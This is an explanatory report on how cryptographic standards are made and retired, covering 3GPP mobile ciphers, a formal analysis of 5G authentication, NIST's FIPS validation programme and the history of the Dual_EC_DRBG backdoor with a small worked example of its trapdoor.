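In 2013, 3GPP agreed to remove GEA-1 from phones, two years after Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette reverse-engineered it and demonstrated an attack on stage. When Beierle and colleagues wrote their paper, phones still had to include GEA-2. They asked ETSI to change this, and ETSI decided that smartphones should drop GEA-2 too, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021). GSMA lists GEA-2 as prohibited in phones from Release 16.

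### Published designs and a spare

3G brought public algorithms with 128-bit keys. SAGE has specified all the standard ciphers that 3GPP has written for its own networks since then, and it typically starts from a design that cryptographers have already studied for years:

| Network | Ciphers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 3G | KASUMI, later also SNOW 3G | Devices should have both |
| 4G and 5G | SNOW 3G, AES | Mandatory |
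| 4G and 5G | ZUC, added at the request of Chinese operators | Optional |
| 5G, 256-bit | SNOW 5G, AES-256, ZUC-256 | Published in 2026 |

This answers some of the worry about closed expert groups. SAGE has few members, but when it adapts a published cipher it benefits from other people's attacks on the original, and anyone can attack the new version once it is published. The adapted version may still be weaker than the original. Cryptographers have found a theoretical attack on KASUMI that uses several related keys, although GSMA doesn't consider it significant for the way 3G uses the cipher.

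Ericsson claims that essentially every algorithm from NIST, the CFRG and SAGE since 2000 has withstood practical attack. An Ericsson employee chairs SAGE, so the company is partly judging its own work, but the claim fits what outside cryptographers have published about the ciphers in the table. SAGE's record is also a small sample compared with the contests. It has produced only a handful of designs in 25 years, most of them closely related to ciphers that had already survived public study.

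3GPP also requires at least two algorithms, whereas NIST chose one in the AES contest. Manufacturers build these ciphers into hardware and people keep phones for years, so a standards body can't replace a broken one quickly. With two strong ciphers in every phone and base station, an operator can switch to the second by changing a setting. GSMA warns that a network with only one might have to turn encryption off if someone broke it. The second cipher requires an extra circuit in each device. One attack is less likely to break both ciphers because AES scrambles blocks of data, while SNOW 3G generates a keystream.

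GSMA recommends the same precaution for the algorithms that authenticate subscribers. It says SIM chips that users cannot remove should support both Milenage, which SAGE built from AES, and TUAK, which SAGE built from Keccak. TUAK's Keccak parameters differ slightly from those that NIST later fixed for SHA-3.

Most of the other cryptography in a mobile network comes from outside 3GPP. A 3GPP inventory (2026) lists TLS and many other IETF protocols, which protect links inside and between networks. 3GPP writes profiles that specify which versions and options of these protocols equipment must support. It has often been stricter than the IETF, and Ericsson notes that it forbade TLS 1.1 and required support for TLS 1.3 early. 3GPP decided to wait for NIST to standardise post-quantum schemes and for the IETF to add them to its protocols.

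Removing old algorithms takes much longer than adding new ones because base stations have to work with phones built for much older releases. Before 3GPP forbids a weak algorithm, a strong alternative must have been mandatory for several releases, and three releases take about four and a half years.

The newest ciphers were also late. A 3GPP study had found no urgent need for 256-bit keys, but governments wanted them, and the existing ciphers ran slowly on the general-purpose computers that operators increasingly use instead of special hardware. SA3 therefore asked SAGE for a new set. SAGE expected to finish the radio ciphers by November 2022, according to ETSI's *Special Committee (SC) Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) Activity Report 2022* (2022). 3GPP had published them by May 2026, when Preuß Mattsson's *3GPP Publishes Specifications for New High-Performance 256-Bit Algorithms*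 (2026) announced SNOW 5G, AES-256 and ZUC-256, each in versions for encryption, integrity and the two combined. He did not say whether phones would have to support any of them.

Some of the delay probably allowed better analysis. The new ciphers use GCM-SST, which adds an authentication tag, a short code that lets the receiver detect changes to a message. If the tag has t bits, an attacker who makes v forgery attempts should expect about v/2^t successes. With a billion attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 20% against today's 32-bit tags and roughly one in 20 billion against 64-bit tags. Ericsson's cryptographers took GCM-SST to the CFRG and NIST before 3GPP published its specifications. A reviewer, Lindell, pointed out that without protection against replayed messages it is no stronger than the older method it improves on, and seven other cryptographers then worked out bounds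 on its security.

SAGE also produced a 256-bit replacement for Milenage, which ETSI's *SAGE Activity Report 2023* (2023) describes. One version uses Rijndael with 256-bit blocks, a block size that NIST left out of the AES standard. The other uses ordinary AES with a 256-bit key, so manufacturers can reuse their existing circuits. Both come with proofs that an attacker can't learn the long-term key, even with nearly 2^128 queries.

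Export rules also affected the publication of these documents. ETSI and 3GPP have their offices in France, and for years the GSMA published SAGE's specifications from the United Kingdom instead. According to Preuß Mattsson, France has now exempted mass-market cryptography, and ETSI and 3GPP plan to publish more of the specifications themselves, including SAGE's originals.

### Required in the phone, optional in the network

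Like TLS 1.2, 3GPP's specifications usually make ciphers mandatory to implement but not to use. The network picks a cipher that the phone supports, following the operator's order of preference.

From 2004, 3GPP required phones to support GEA-3, a GPRS data cipher built on KASUMI and much stronger than the earlier GEA-1 and GEA-2. But seven years later, Nohl and Melette found that most operators were still using the older ciphers and that some didn't encrypt at all.

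Every generation has a null cipher, named like the others (A5/0, GEA0, EEA0, NEA0), that leaves data unencrypted. It has legitimate uses. A phone without a SIM card shares no key with any network but should still be able to make an emergency call, and some countries prohibit encryption. GSMA advises operators to ban the null cipher in all other cases, but its guidance is not binding, and it concedes that the "vast majority" of operators may not know about the guidance and probably keep their suppliers' default settings. In practice, a few equipment makers therefore decide how well many networks protect their users.

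3GPP's main security specification for 5G, TS 33.501, requires phones and base stations to support integrity protection for user data, but lets each operator decide whether to use it, because it adds bytes and processing to every packet. Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing data. The AES-based cipher XORs a keystream with the message, so flipping one bit of the encrypted packet flips the same bit of the decrypted one. An attacker who knows a packet's destination address can therefore change it without knowing the key.

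The same gap affects one of 5G's main improvements, the encryption of a phone's permanent identity. In earlier generations, phones sometimes sent this identity unencrypted, and devices known as IMSI catchers collected it to track people. A 5G phone can encrypt it with its operator's public key, using either Curve25519 or an older NIST curve. Phones must support both curves, but there is also a null scheme that leaves the identity unencrypted. GSMA marks this scheme as "not recommended".

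Where 3GPP leaves a choice entirely to operators, mistakes can last a long time. In 2022, 24 years after researchers broke the first version of COMP128, the GSMA was still telling any operator that used it to phase it out as soon as possible.

### Checking the 5G authentication protocol

Good ciphers do little for a user if the network sets up its keys with the wrong phone. In 5G, a protocol called 5G AKA (authentication and key agreement) prevents this. It involves the subscriber's phone and SIM card, the home network (the subscriber's own operator) and the serving network, whose base station the phone is using. When a subscriber travels abroad, the serving network belongs to a foreign company that the home network may not fully trust.

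The SIM card and the home network share a long-term secret key and a counter. A run of the protocol goes like this:

1. The phone encrypts its identity for the home network and sends it through the serving network.
2. The home network picks a random number and computes an authentication code over that number and the current counter. It sends these to the serving network with a session key and a hash of the answer it expects.
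3. The serving network passes the random number, the hidden counter and the code to the phone, which checks the code and then checks that the counter is higher than its own.
4. If both checks succeed, the phone computes its answer and the same session key. The serving network compares the answer with the hash and forwards it to the home network.
5. The home network confirms the answer and tells the serving network who the subscriber is.

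Basin, Dreier and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication*, tested this protocol while 3GPP was finishing its first 5G release. They first had to work out what the protocol was supposed to guarantee from statements scattered over 722 pages in four documents, and they translated each statement into an exact definition. For example, the requirement that the serving network authenticate the subscriber became a rule that whenever the network completes a run that appears to be with a given subscriber, that subscriber has taken part in a run with that network.

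The team then modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that researchers had used to check drafts of TLS 1.3. Tamarin starts from a state in which a goal has failed and searches backwards for a sequence of messages that would lead there. If it finds one, that sequence is an attack, and if it exhausts the possibilities, it has proved that the protocol meets the goal. The search may also never end, so the team spent months writing strategies to guide it.

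For each goal, Basin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of assumptions that made it hold. They proved the goal under those assumptions, then showed that dropping any one of them allowed an attack. A later version of *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* reports 124 statements in total, which Tamarin settled in about five hours.

The standard's goals did not require the phone and the serving network to agree on the session key, even though agreeing on a key is the main purpose of such a protocol. They also did not require a new key for each session. If a key could recur, an attacker might replay old user data and the phone would accept it.

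The protocol also failed some goals that the standard did state. The home network sent the session key in one message and the subscriber's identity in a later one. If two subscribers were connecting at once, nothing guaranteed that the serving network would match each identity to the right key, so an attacker could use the service and have someone else billed for it. An earlier draft had sent both together. The 3GPP editors seem to have separated them so that the home network would not reveal a subscriber's identity to a dishonest serving network before the subscriber had answered. Separating them introduced the authentication flaw, which took a complete model of the protocol to find.

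Another weakness was that an attacker could pose as a serving network until the phone first used the session key, and the standard did not require the phone to wait for that confirmation of the network's identity. Basin and colleagues proposed including the serving network's name in the authentication code, and proved that this removes the problem without an extra exchange of messages.

Analysis with Tamarin proved that the encrypted identity stays secret even from an attacker who runs a fake base station, but it also found a way to track people. The attacker records the serving network's message from one subscriber's session and later replays it to any phone nearby. A different subscriber's phone rejects the code and reports a code failure. The original subscriber's phone accepts the code but reports a synchronisation failure because the counter is old. The attacker can therefore tell whether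 the same person has come back.

Researchers had published a version of this attack on 3G in 2012. 3GPP had formally analysed the 3G protocol, but assumed that the counters were always synchronised, which left out the error message that the attack uses. The 5G standard aimed to protect privacy only against attackers who listen and never transmit. Basin and colleagues considered that unrealistic, because people can build fake base stations from freely available software and hardware.

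According to *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025), 3GPP fixed the other flaws, including the billing error, but left the tracking attack in place. The GSMA also added the 2018 work to its hall of fame for security research. Basin worked on both papers, so this account of the response isn't independent, and it doesn't go through the recommendations one by one. *Active Attack Resilience in 5G* (2025) proposes a new protocol to deal with active attackers and cites a second Tamarin analysis that found possible race conditions, where the outcome depends on the order in which messages arrive.

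Fixing the tracking attack would have required hiding from outsiders which of the two checks had failed, and that would have been a substantial change to a design inherited from 3G. The counter exists because SIM cards in 3G and 4G could not generate random numbers. 5G SIM cards can, so a later protocol could have the phone send its own random challenge and drop the counter.

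## Testing, compulsion and retirement

3GPP can make a cipher compulsory because operators buy only phones and base stations that meet its specifications. NIST gets a similar effect through the purchases of one very large customer, the US federal government. The law requires agencies to follow FIPS, but a standard protects an agency's data only once someone has built it into a product, a laboratory has tested that product, and the agency has bought it.

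### How the duty reaches a buyer

Officials who buy a router or a database need more specific instructions than the law gives them, and they get these from security controls, the safeguards that an agency must apply to its systems. NIST publishes a catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. Control SC-13 requires an agency to list everything it uses cryptography for and to implement a particular type for each use. As Regenscheid shows in his March 2026 update, the catalogue leaves the type blank for the agency to fill in. Contractors who hold sensitive government information follow a shorter list, SP 800-171, and its current edition has the same blank. The previous edition, on which defence contracts have relied, requires FIPS-validated cryptography.

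If an agency encrypts its files with a product that has no validation certificate, NIST treats those files as plain text, however good the software is.

The White House adds deadlines through Executive Order 14412 (Federal Register, 2026), which requires agencies to use post-quantum key establishment in their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It also gave the officials who write federal purchasing rules 180 days from June 22, 2026 to propose a rule requiring covered contractors to comply with NIST's FIPS by the end of 2030. Two days after the order, Vought's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to submit migration plans. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending. His memorandum does not cover national security systems, which follow the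 NSA's requirements.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, congressional auditors checked whether 24 large agencies had listed their vulnerable cryptography, estimated the cost of replacing it and tested the replacements. None had fully done all three.

### From test answers to a certificate

NIST runs two testing programmes. One checks that an implementation computes an algorithm correctly. The other, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), checks the whole module, meaning the chip, device or software library that contains the algorithms and handles the keys. NIST runs the CMVP jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and both countries' governments accept its certificates. A new module goes through five steps:

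1. The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory. There are more than 20 worldwide.
2. A NIST server sends test inputs to the implementation and compares the outputs with the correct answers.
3. The laboratory tests the module against FIPS 140-3, the standard for cryptographic modules.
4. Government reviewers read the laboratory's report and send back questions for the laboratory and the manufacturer to answer.
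5. The CMVP issues a certificate, normally for five years.

Known answers are easy to produce for AES because the same key and block always give the same result. One AES test feeds each output back in as the next input a thousand times, which gives a rare error more chances to appear. ML-KEM normally uses fresh random bytes, so the test server supplies those bytes to ensure that only one answer is correct. To match the known answers, a manufacturer must also use any constants the test assumes, which later mattered for Dual_EC_DRBG.

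FIPS 140-3 builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. Among other things, it requires a module to test itself, control who may use which functions and be able to erase its keys. It has four levels. Vendors of software libraries usually aim for the first, which requires little physical protection. A device at the fourth must erase its secrets when someone tampers with it.

In the programme's early years, NIST reported that laboratory testing had found security flaws in about half of 164 modules and about a quarter of 332 algorithm implementations.

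Regenscheid reports that 91 implementations of ML-KEM, 81 of ML-DSA and 33 of SLH-DSA had passed the algorithm tests by March 2026. But federal buyers need a certificate for the module, and far fewer products had one that covered these algorithms. Hurst (2026) compiled the public records in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* and found that 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA by December. Seventeen were for software and six for hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store keys.

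### The queue

Step 4 has caused the worst delays. The CMVP began accepting FIPS 140-3 modules for review in 2022, and by February 2024 only 19 had received certificates, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. To clear the backlog, the CMVP offered interim certificates that lasted two years instead of five. The testing laboratory atsec acknowledged in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that these certificates provided less assurance, because reviewers had examined the modules less rigorously.

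In September 2025, 236 modules were still in process. Lawlor (2025), of the testing firm Lightship Security, estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff and reported that it aimed to clear its queue by mid-2026.

NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 183 entries on November 23, 2026, and only 12 of them were waiting for review to begin. Eight of the 12 had joined the queue within the previous four weeks. The other four, all solid-state drives from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025. About 50 modules were back with their laboratories, which had to answer reviewers' comments.

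NIST publishes no average waiting time, and the dates on its list show only when a module entered its current stage. Individual cases suggest that the process still takes many months. OpenSSL, a widely used software library, released a version with ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025 and received its certificate 19 months later. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that his company, SafeLogic, had submitted a post-quantum module on May 19, 2026. Six months later, reviewers were still dealing with comments on it. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000. Its estimate of nearly two years before review begins no longer fits NIST's list.

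The June executive order also gave NIST 180 days to speed up validation. Shorter reviews would help buyers, but they may require tradeoffs like those NIST made with the interim certificates.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers a particular version of a module on particular platforms. If the manufacturer repairs a security flaw inside the module, the certificate does not cover the repaired version, and the laboratory has to submit the change. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) provides separate procedures for updates and for newly discovered flaws. Until the CMVP approves the change, an agency must choose between certified software with a known flaw and repaired software without a certificate.

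Small integration choices, such as the target platform, the build configuration and the use of a hybrid, can also take a product outside its certificate (Ishikiriyama 2026, *Updates on the wolfSSL PQ FIPS 140-3 efforts and the v7.0.0 module*). Hurst adds that some manufacturers copy the OpenSSL library into their own programs. Updating OpenSSL on the computer then doesn't update those programs, and customers have to wait for the manufacturer.

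Known-answer tests catch wrong outputs but not timing leaks such as KyberSlash. FIPS 140-3 has a section on such leaks, but NIST opened its validation programme without specifying tests for that section, so manufacturers could mark it as not applicable.

Some weak keys also pass every functional test. In 2017 a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that Infineon chips generated RSA keys from primes with a hidden pattern, which let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. The keys encrypted and signed correctly, and some affected products had passed government certification. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

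Tests can also miss a bug when the code that contains it generated the expected answers. *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a bug that makes the secret numbers behind an ML-DSA signature repeat in pairs. The signatures still verify, but Bernstein's program recovers the signing key from two of them in under a second. In 2017, both official implementations of Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, had this bug, and they passed their tests because they had also generated the expected answers. NIST's server should catch the bug, since its answers come from separate code, but only in the functions and configurations that the laboratory tests.

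Other vulnerabilities are in the code around the cryptography. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner studied 312 published vulnerabilities in eight major cryptographic libraries from 2010 to 2020. Only 27% were cryptographic errors, while 37% were memory management errors. On average, a vulnerability remained exploitable for just over five years. Several of these libraries, including OpenSSL, had certified versions during that decade. The study did not compare certified and uncertified code, so it can't show how many flaws validation prevented.

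Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL disclosed in 2014, let attackers read a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. OpenSSL had a certified cryptographic module, but the bug was outside it, in the code that handled TLS messages. A server that used only validated cryptography could therefore still leak its private key.

Bernstein has forecast how many vulnerabilities ML-DSA software will have, using data from Blessing and colleagues, who found between 0.45 and 1.19 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code added. He assumes that 50 ML-DSA libraries will come into use, each with 2,000 to 4,000 lines of new code, which implies roughly 100 vulnerabilities, or two per library. If one in eight is severe enough to let an attacker forge signatures, about a quarter of the libraries will have such a vulnerability when they first ship.

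Ivezic treats these numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates, and Bernstein chose the assumptions to support his case for hybrids. The historical rate may also be too high for libraries whose developers use better tools. But a figure several times lower would still be worrying for software that agencies must install by a fixed date.

### Compulsion without a law

Many organisations outside the federal government use NIST's cryptography because laws or contracts put them at a disadvantage if they don't. Under US health-privacy rules, a hospital that loses patient records must notify the patients unless the records were secured, for example by encryption that follows NIST's guidance. Payment card companies impose their own security rules by contract on businesses that handle card data. Those rules required businesses to stop relying on the earliest versions of TLS by June 30, 2018, except for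 some payment terminals.

Browser makers have the most direct power. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, a company whose signatures browsers trust. If browsers reject the signature, visitors see a full-page warning and most of them leave.

Browser makers helped phase out SHA-1 by rejecting certificates that relied on it. NIST had told agencies to stop making signatures with SHA-1 after 2013, but many websites still had certificates that used it. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities set common rules, barred authorities from issuing such certificates from January 1, 2016. Chrome began rejecting the remaining ones in January 2017, and Firefox and Microsoft's browsers followed within months. When researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first actual SHA-1 collision in February 2017, few public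 websites still depended on the function.

The same companies can also speed up adoption. Browsers turned on post-quantum key exchange without any law requiring it and, as Hurst notes, without waiting for validated modules. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* reports that Google has set a 2029 target for its own migration, a year ahead of the first federal deadline. This approach works where a few firms control one end of every connection and can update their software every few weeks, but nobody has that kind of control over factory equipment.

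### What AES was worth

NIST commissioned a study of the economic benefit of AES and its validation programmes. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) estimated the benefit at $250 billion, which NIST called a minimum when it announced the result. Schneier (2018), in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit*, wrote that he had no idea how to begin assessing the study.

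Leech and colleagues surveyed organisations that make or use encryption, reaching many of them through professional associations. They asked what the organisations would have done if AES had never existed, and grouped the answers into seven kinds of avoided cost. They did not try to count the attacks that AES prevented. They could put a dollar value on the benefits reported by 74 of the 169 respondents, and extrapolated from those 74 to all 169, then to selected sectors of the US economy.

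The study gives the first of its three totals in 1996 value and the other two in 2017 value, which hides how they relate. Converting the first at 7% a year, the rate that OMB sets for such projects, gives a fairer comparison:

| Who the estimate covers | Net benefit, 2017 value | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 74 respondents who reported benefits | About $3.5 billion | $29 |
| All 169 respondents | $8.8 billion | $70 |
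| Selected sectors of the economy | $250 billion | $1,976 |

Only about 1.4% of the headline figure comes from benefits that respondents reported. The rest depends on the assumption that other organisations gained in proportion, which is doubtful because people who answer a difficult survey about AES have probably gained more from it than most. Leech and colleagues also found that few respondents had wanted stronger keys than Triple DES provided, and that organisations put off switching because of the cost.

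The comparison with a world without AES is also uncertain. Rijndael and its rivals were already public, and another body might have standardised one of them if NIST had not. In that case, NIST deserves credit only for making the choice sooner and getting more people to accept it.

Calling $250 billion a minimum is hard to defend, since it is the largest of the three estimates. The smallest is more convincing. If the 74 respondents had overstated their benefits tenfold and nobody else had benefited, AES would still have repaid its cost nearly three times.

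### Retirement

NIST usually retires an algorithm in stages, first deprecating it and then disallowing it. Agencies may still use a deprecated algorithm but must accept the risk. Once NIST disallows it, they may no longer use it to protect new data, though NIST often lets them decrypt old files or check old signatures. SP 800-131A gives the status of each algorithm and key length. According to Encryption Consulting, a security firm, the 2019 edition was still current in mid-2026, and a draft replacement would raise the minimum security level from 112 bits to 128.

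| Scheme | Federal standard from | Public warning | End of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1998: a machine finds a key in 56 hours | Withdrawn in May 2005 |
| Triple DES | 1999 | 2016: practical attack on long connections | No new encryption after 2023 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005: collisions easier than designed | No new signatures after 2013, all other uses by the end of 2030 |
| RSA and elliptic-curve schemes | 1998 onwards | 1994: a quantum algorithm that would break them | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

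Triple DES outlived DES by nearly two decades. Its weak point was its 64-bit block size rather than its key. Once about 2^32 blocks (some 34 gigabytes) have been encrypted under the same key, two of the encrypted blocks are likely to match. In a common mode of operation, a match reveals the XOR of two pieces of the message. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used this to recover a login cookie from 785 gigabytes of web traffic. NIST responded by limiting each set of keys to 2^20 blocks, about eight megabytes, and then set the 2023 retirement date.

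SHA-1 will have stayed in use for 25 years after Wang's attack. Some of its uses, such as the codes that detect tampering with a message, don't depend on collisions being hard to find, so NIST saw less urgency in ending them. NIST can also enforce the final date, because after 2030 federal agencies will not be able to buy modules that still use SHA-1.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), the draft of NIST's IR 8547, proposed a schedule for retiring today's quantum-vulnerable public-key schemes. NIST issued the final version on October 27, 2026, according to its *News & Updates* page. NIST will deprecate these schemes after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

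The 2030 deprecation may now cover more schemes. According to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the draft deprecated only schemes at the 112-bit security level, which includes RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) and MeriTalk describe the final version as deprecating all the vulnerable public-key schemes in 2030.

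IR 8547 is guidance and binds nobody by itself, but Vought's memorandum, issued four months before NIST finished the report, requires agencies to align their plans with it or its successor. Both OMB and NIST accept hybrids only as a temporary measure. Vought calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", but Bernstein's count of broken schemes and buggy libraries makes that judgment hard to accept for the next few years.

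NIST also retires its tests. On September 21, 2026, the CMVP was due to move every certificate issued under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list. Agencies can keep using modules with those certificates in existing systems, but new systems need FIPS 140-3 modules.

NIST estimates that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from a standard's publication to its full use. At that pace, counting from August 2024, the post-quantum transition would end between 2034 and 2044, so meeting the 2035 date would require it to be among the fastest. Agencies can't speed this up on their own, because they depend on other people's certificates. Hurst points out that an agency may face a deadline when none of the products it is allowed to use can meet it.

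## Dual_EC_DRBG: how a standard came to carry a suspected backdoor

A validation certificate confirms that a product follows a standard, so it can't protect users from a flaw in the standard. In June 2006 NIST published SP 800-90, its guidance on generating random numbers, which included an algorithm called Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone who knew one secret number could predict the algorithm's output. The NSA had supplied the algorithm and the constants that determine this number, and many cryptographers believe the agency kept the number to read other people's traffic. NIST did not remove the algorithm from the final text until June 2015.

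### Random numbers and the state behind them

Cryptographic software needs random numbers. Some, such as keys, must stay secret. Others, called nonces, only have to differ each time, and the software sends them unencrypted. When a browser connects to a website over TLS, for example, the server sends a random nonce and picks a secret number for the key exchange. Both usually come from the same generator.

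A computer gathers a little true randomness from events such as the timing of keystrokes, then uses an algorithm to stretch it into as many random-looking bits as it needs. NIST calls such an algorithm a deterministic random bit generator (DRBG). The generator keeps a secret number called the state. At each step it computes an output from the state, then replaces the state with a new one. Someone who learns the state can compute every later output, including any used as keys, so a good generator must make it infeasible to work out the state from its outputs.

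SP 800-90 specified four generators. Three used hash functions or block ciphers. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC for short, used an elliptic curve and two fixed points on it, P and Q. If the state is s, each step computes two things:

- output = x(sQ)
- next state = x(sP)

sQ is the sum of s copies of Q under the curve's addition rule, and x() gives the first coordinate of a point. Finding s from sQ is the same hard problem that protects an elliptic-curve key exchange, so the output seems to reveal nothing.

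### How one output reveals the next state

On the curves NIST uses, every point is a multiple of every nonzero point, so there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Finding d from P and Q alone would take about 2^128 operations on the 256-bit curve, but a designer who picks d first and computes one point from the other already knows it.

Suppose an attacker knows d and sees one complete output, x(sQ). The curve equation gives the second coordinate, so the attacker has the whole point R = sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

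dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The attacker never learns s and doesn't need it.

A very small curve shows the arithmetic. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with all calculations modulo 17. Let Q = (5,1) and P = 7Q, so the secret number d is 7. The first seven multiples of Q are:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nQ | (5,1) | (6,3) | (10,6) | (3,1) | (9,16) | (16,13) | (0,6) |

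The multiples start again after 19, so 21Q is the same point as 2Q. Now suppose the generator is in state 3.

1. The generator computes 3Q = (10,6) and outputs 10.
2. It computes 3P = 21Q = 2Q = (6,3), so its next state is 6.
3. The attacker sees the 10 and puts it into the curve equation. 10³ + 2×10 + 2 is 1,022, which leaves 2 when divided by 17. The square roots of 2 modulo 17 are 6 and 11, so the attacker takes the point (10,6).
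4. The attacker multiplies (10,6) by 7 and gets (6,3), so the next state is 6.
5. The attacker computes 6Q = (16,13) and predicts that the next output will be 16, which is correct.

Choosing (10,11) in step 3 would have led to (6,14), which has the same first coordinate, so either choice works for the attacker. With a curve this small, anyone could find d by adding Q to itself until they reached P, but the real curve has about 2^256 points, too many to search this way.

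The real generator also drops the top 16 bits of the coordinate on the 256-bit curve and releases the other 240 bits, or 30 bytes. The attacker therefore has to try all 2^16 values of the missing bits. About half of them don't correspond to any point on the curve, which leaves about 2^15 candidates for the next state. For each candidate, the attacker predicts the next few bytes and compares them with the generator's actual output.

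Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson tested this at Microsoft in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They used their own Q because they didn't know the secret behind the official one. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. A wrong candidate has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching two further bytes, so one of the 2^15 candidates should sometimes match by chance, but a few more bytes would eliminate it.

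Either of two small changes would have prevented the attack. The generator could have dropped half of the coordinate's bits, which would have left an attacker with 2^128 values to try. Or the designers could have derived Q by hashing a published string, so that anyone could check that they had not picked d first.

### From the NSA to NIST, 1998–2006

X9, the committee that writes American standards for the financial industry, began work on random-number generation in 1998 but made little progress until 2003, when it added Dual EC. According to meeting minutes in a 2014 review that NIST commissioned, the NSA contributed Dual EC and a generator based on hash functions, and NIST contributed the other two. NIST's staff concentrated on the generators that didn't use elliptic curves, because they understood those.

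Few outsiders could follow the work. X9's drafts were not free to read, and high membership fees kept most universities out of ANSI, the American standards body above it. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, argue that the NSA started there, and at the international body ISO, to keep academic cryptographers away from the algorithm for as long as possible.

By 2003, ISO already had its own draft on random numbers, which did not include Dual EC and which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. The United States objected to the entire document and supplied a 153-page replacement, based on X9's draft, that included Dual EC. ISO's 2005 standard also included the algorithm. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen reconstruct this episode in *Dual EC* (2015) from ISO's change history and the American comment on the draft. For much of the rest of the history, they rely on documents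 that NIST released under freedom-of-information requests and others that the journalist Jeff Larson obtained. They openly say they think the NSA sabotaged the standard, but they reproduce many of the key documents, so readers can check their account.

NIST wrote SP 800-90 alongside the X9 standard, with nearly the same text. At a NIST workshop in July 2004, Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC. The algorithm ran thousands of times slower than its alternatives. Johnson justified this by its "increased assurance", because its security was supposed to rest on one well-studied mathematical problem. None of the workshop documents included the designer's name.

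That October John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer co-editing the text, emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was, in essence, the public key for some random private key, meaning that someone had picked a secret number k and computed Q = kP. Anyone who has k can compute d almost instantly. (In the toy case k is 11, because 11P = 77Q = Q.) Johnson added that Q could also be generated like the curve's standard base point, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

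Kelsey later wrote that he hadn't understood why this mattered. In a draft of the section on choosing a generator, he had already asked for someone with the right mathematical background, perhaps from the NSA, to check his account of Dual EC. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist on its staff at the time.

In January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company that specialised in elliptic curves, applied for a patent that described the trapdoor and ways to use or avoid it. They apparently did not tell X9, although both took part in its discussions. Ferguson told the committee about the trapdoor later that year, according to Kelsey.

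When the question reached the NSA, the agency said it had generated P and Q in a secure, classified way. It wanted devices that already used those points to be eligible for validation, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST staff accepted this. In his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey recalled that the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat". He also wrote that the obvious solution would have been to replace P and Q with verifiably generated points, but that at least one manufacturer had already built the originals into a product.

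The committee compromised by adding an appendix that explained how to generate alternative points verifiably. The appendix then told readers to use the official points instead, "to avoid using potentially weak points", a passage that *The basic back door* (2014) reproduces. A rule already in the 2004 draft also required the official points in any product that needed a FIPS 140-2 certificate. A manufacturer that distrusted the NSA's points could use one of the other three generators, but it could not get Dual EC certified with different points. Kelsey wrote in 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever generated their own points.

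### The bias that NIST left in

In March 2006, while NIST was still editing the standard, Kristian Gjøsteen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology sent the agency a paper showing that Dual EC's output was not properly random. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of the Technical University of Eindhoven improved on his result and called the generator insecure.

The bias arises because only about half of all 256-bit numbers are first coordinates of points on the curve. There are 2^16 such numbers that end in any given 30-byte output, and typically about 2^15 of them are valid coordinates. That count varies by about 128 either way, so some outputs are roughly 0.4% more likely than others. Gjøsteen acknowledged that this hardly matters in practice, but he thought the flaw unacceptable in a generator so slow that its mathematical basis was the only argument for using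 it.

Dropping more bits would have corrected the bias. It would also have closed the backdoor, which neither paper mentioned. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the 2014 review panel, reported that the NSA told NIST the fix was unnecessary and that NIST agreed. NIST published SP 800-90 in June 2006 without the fix.

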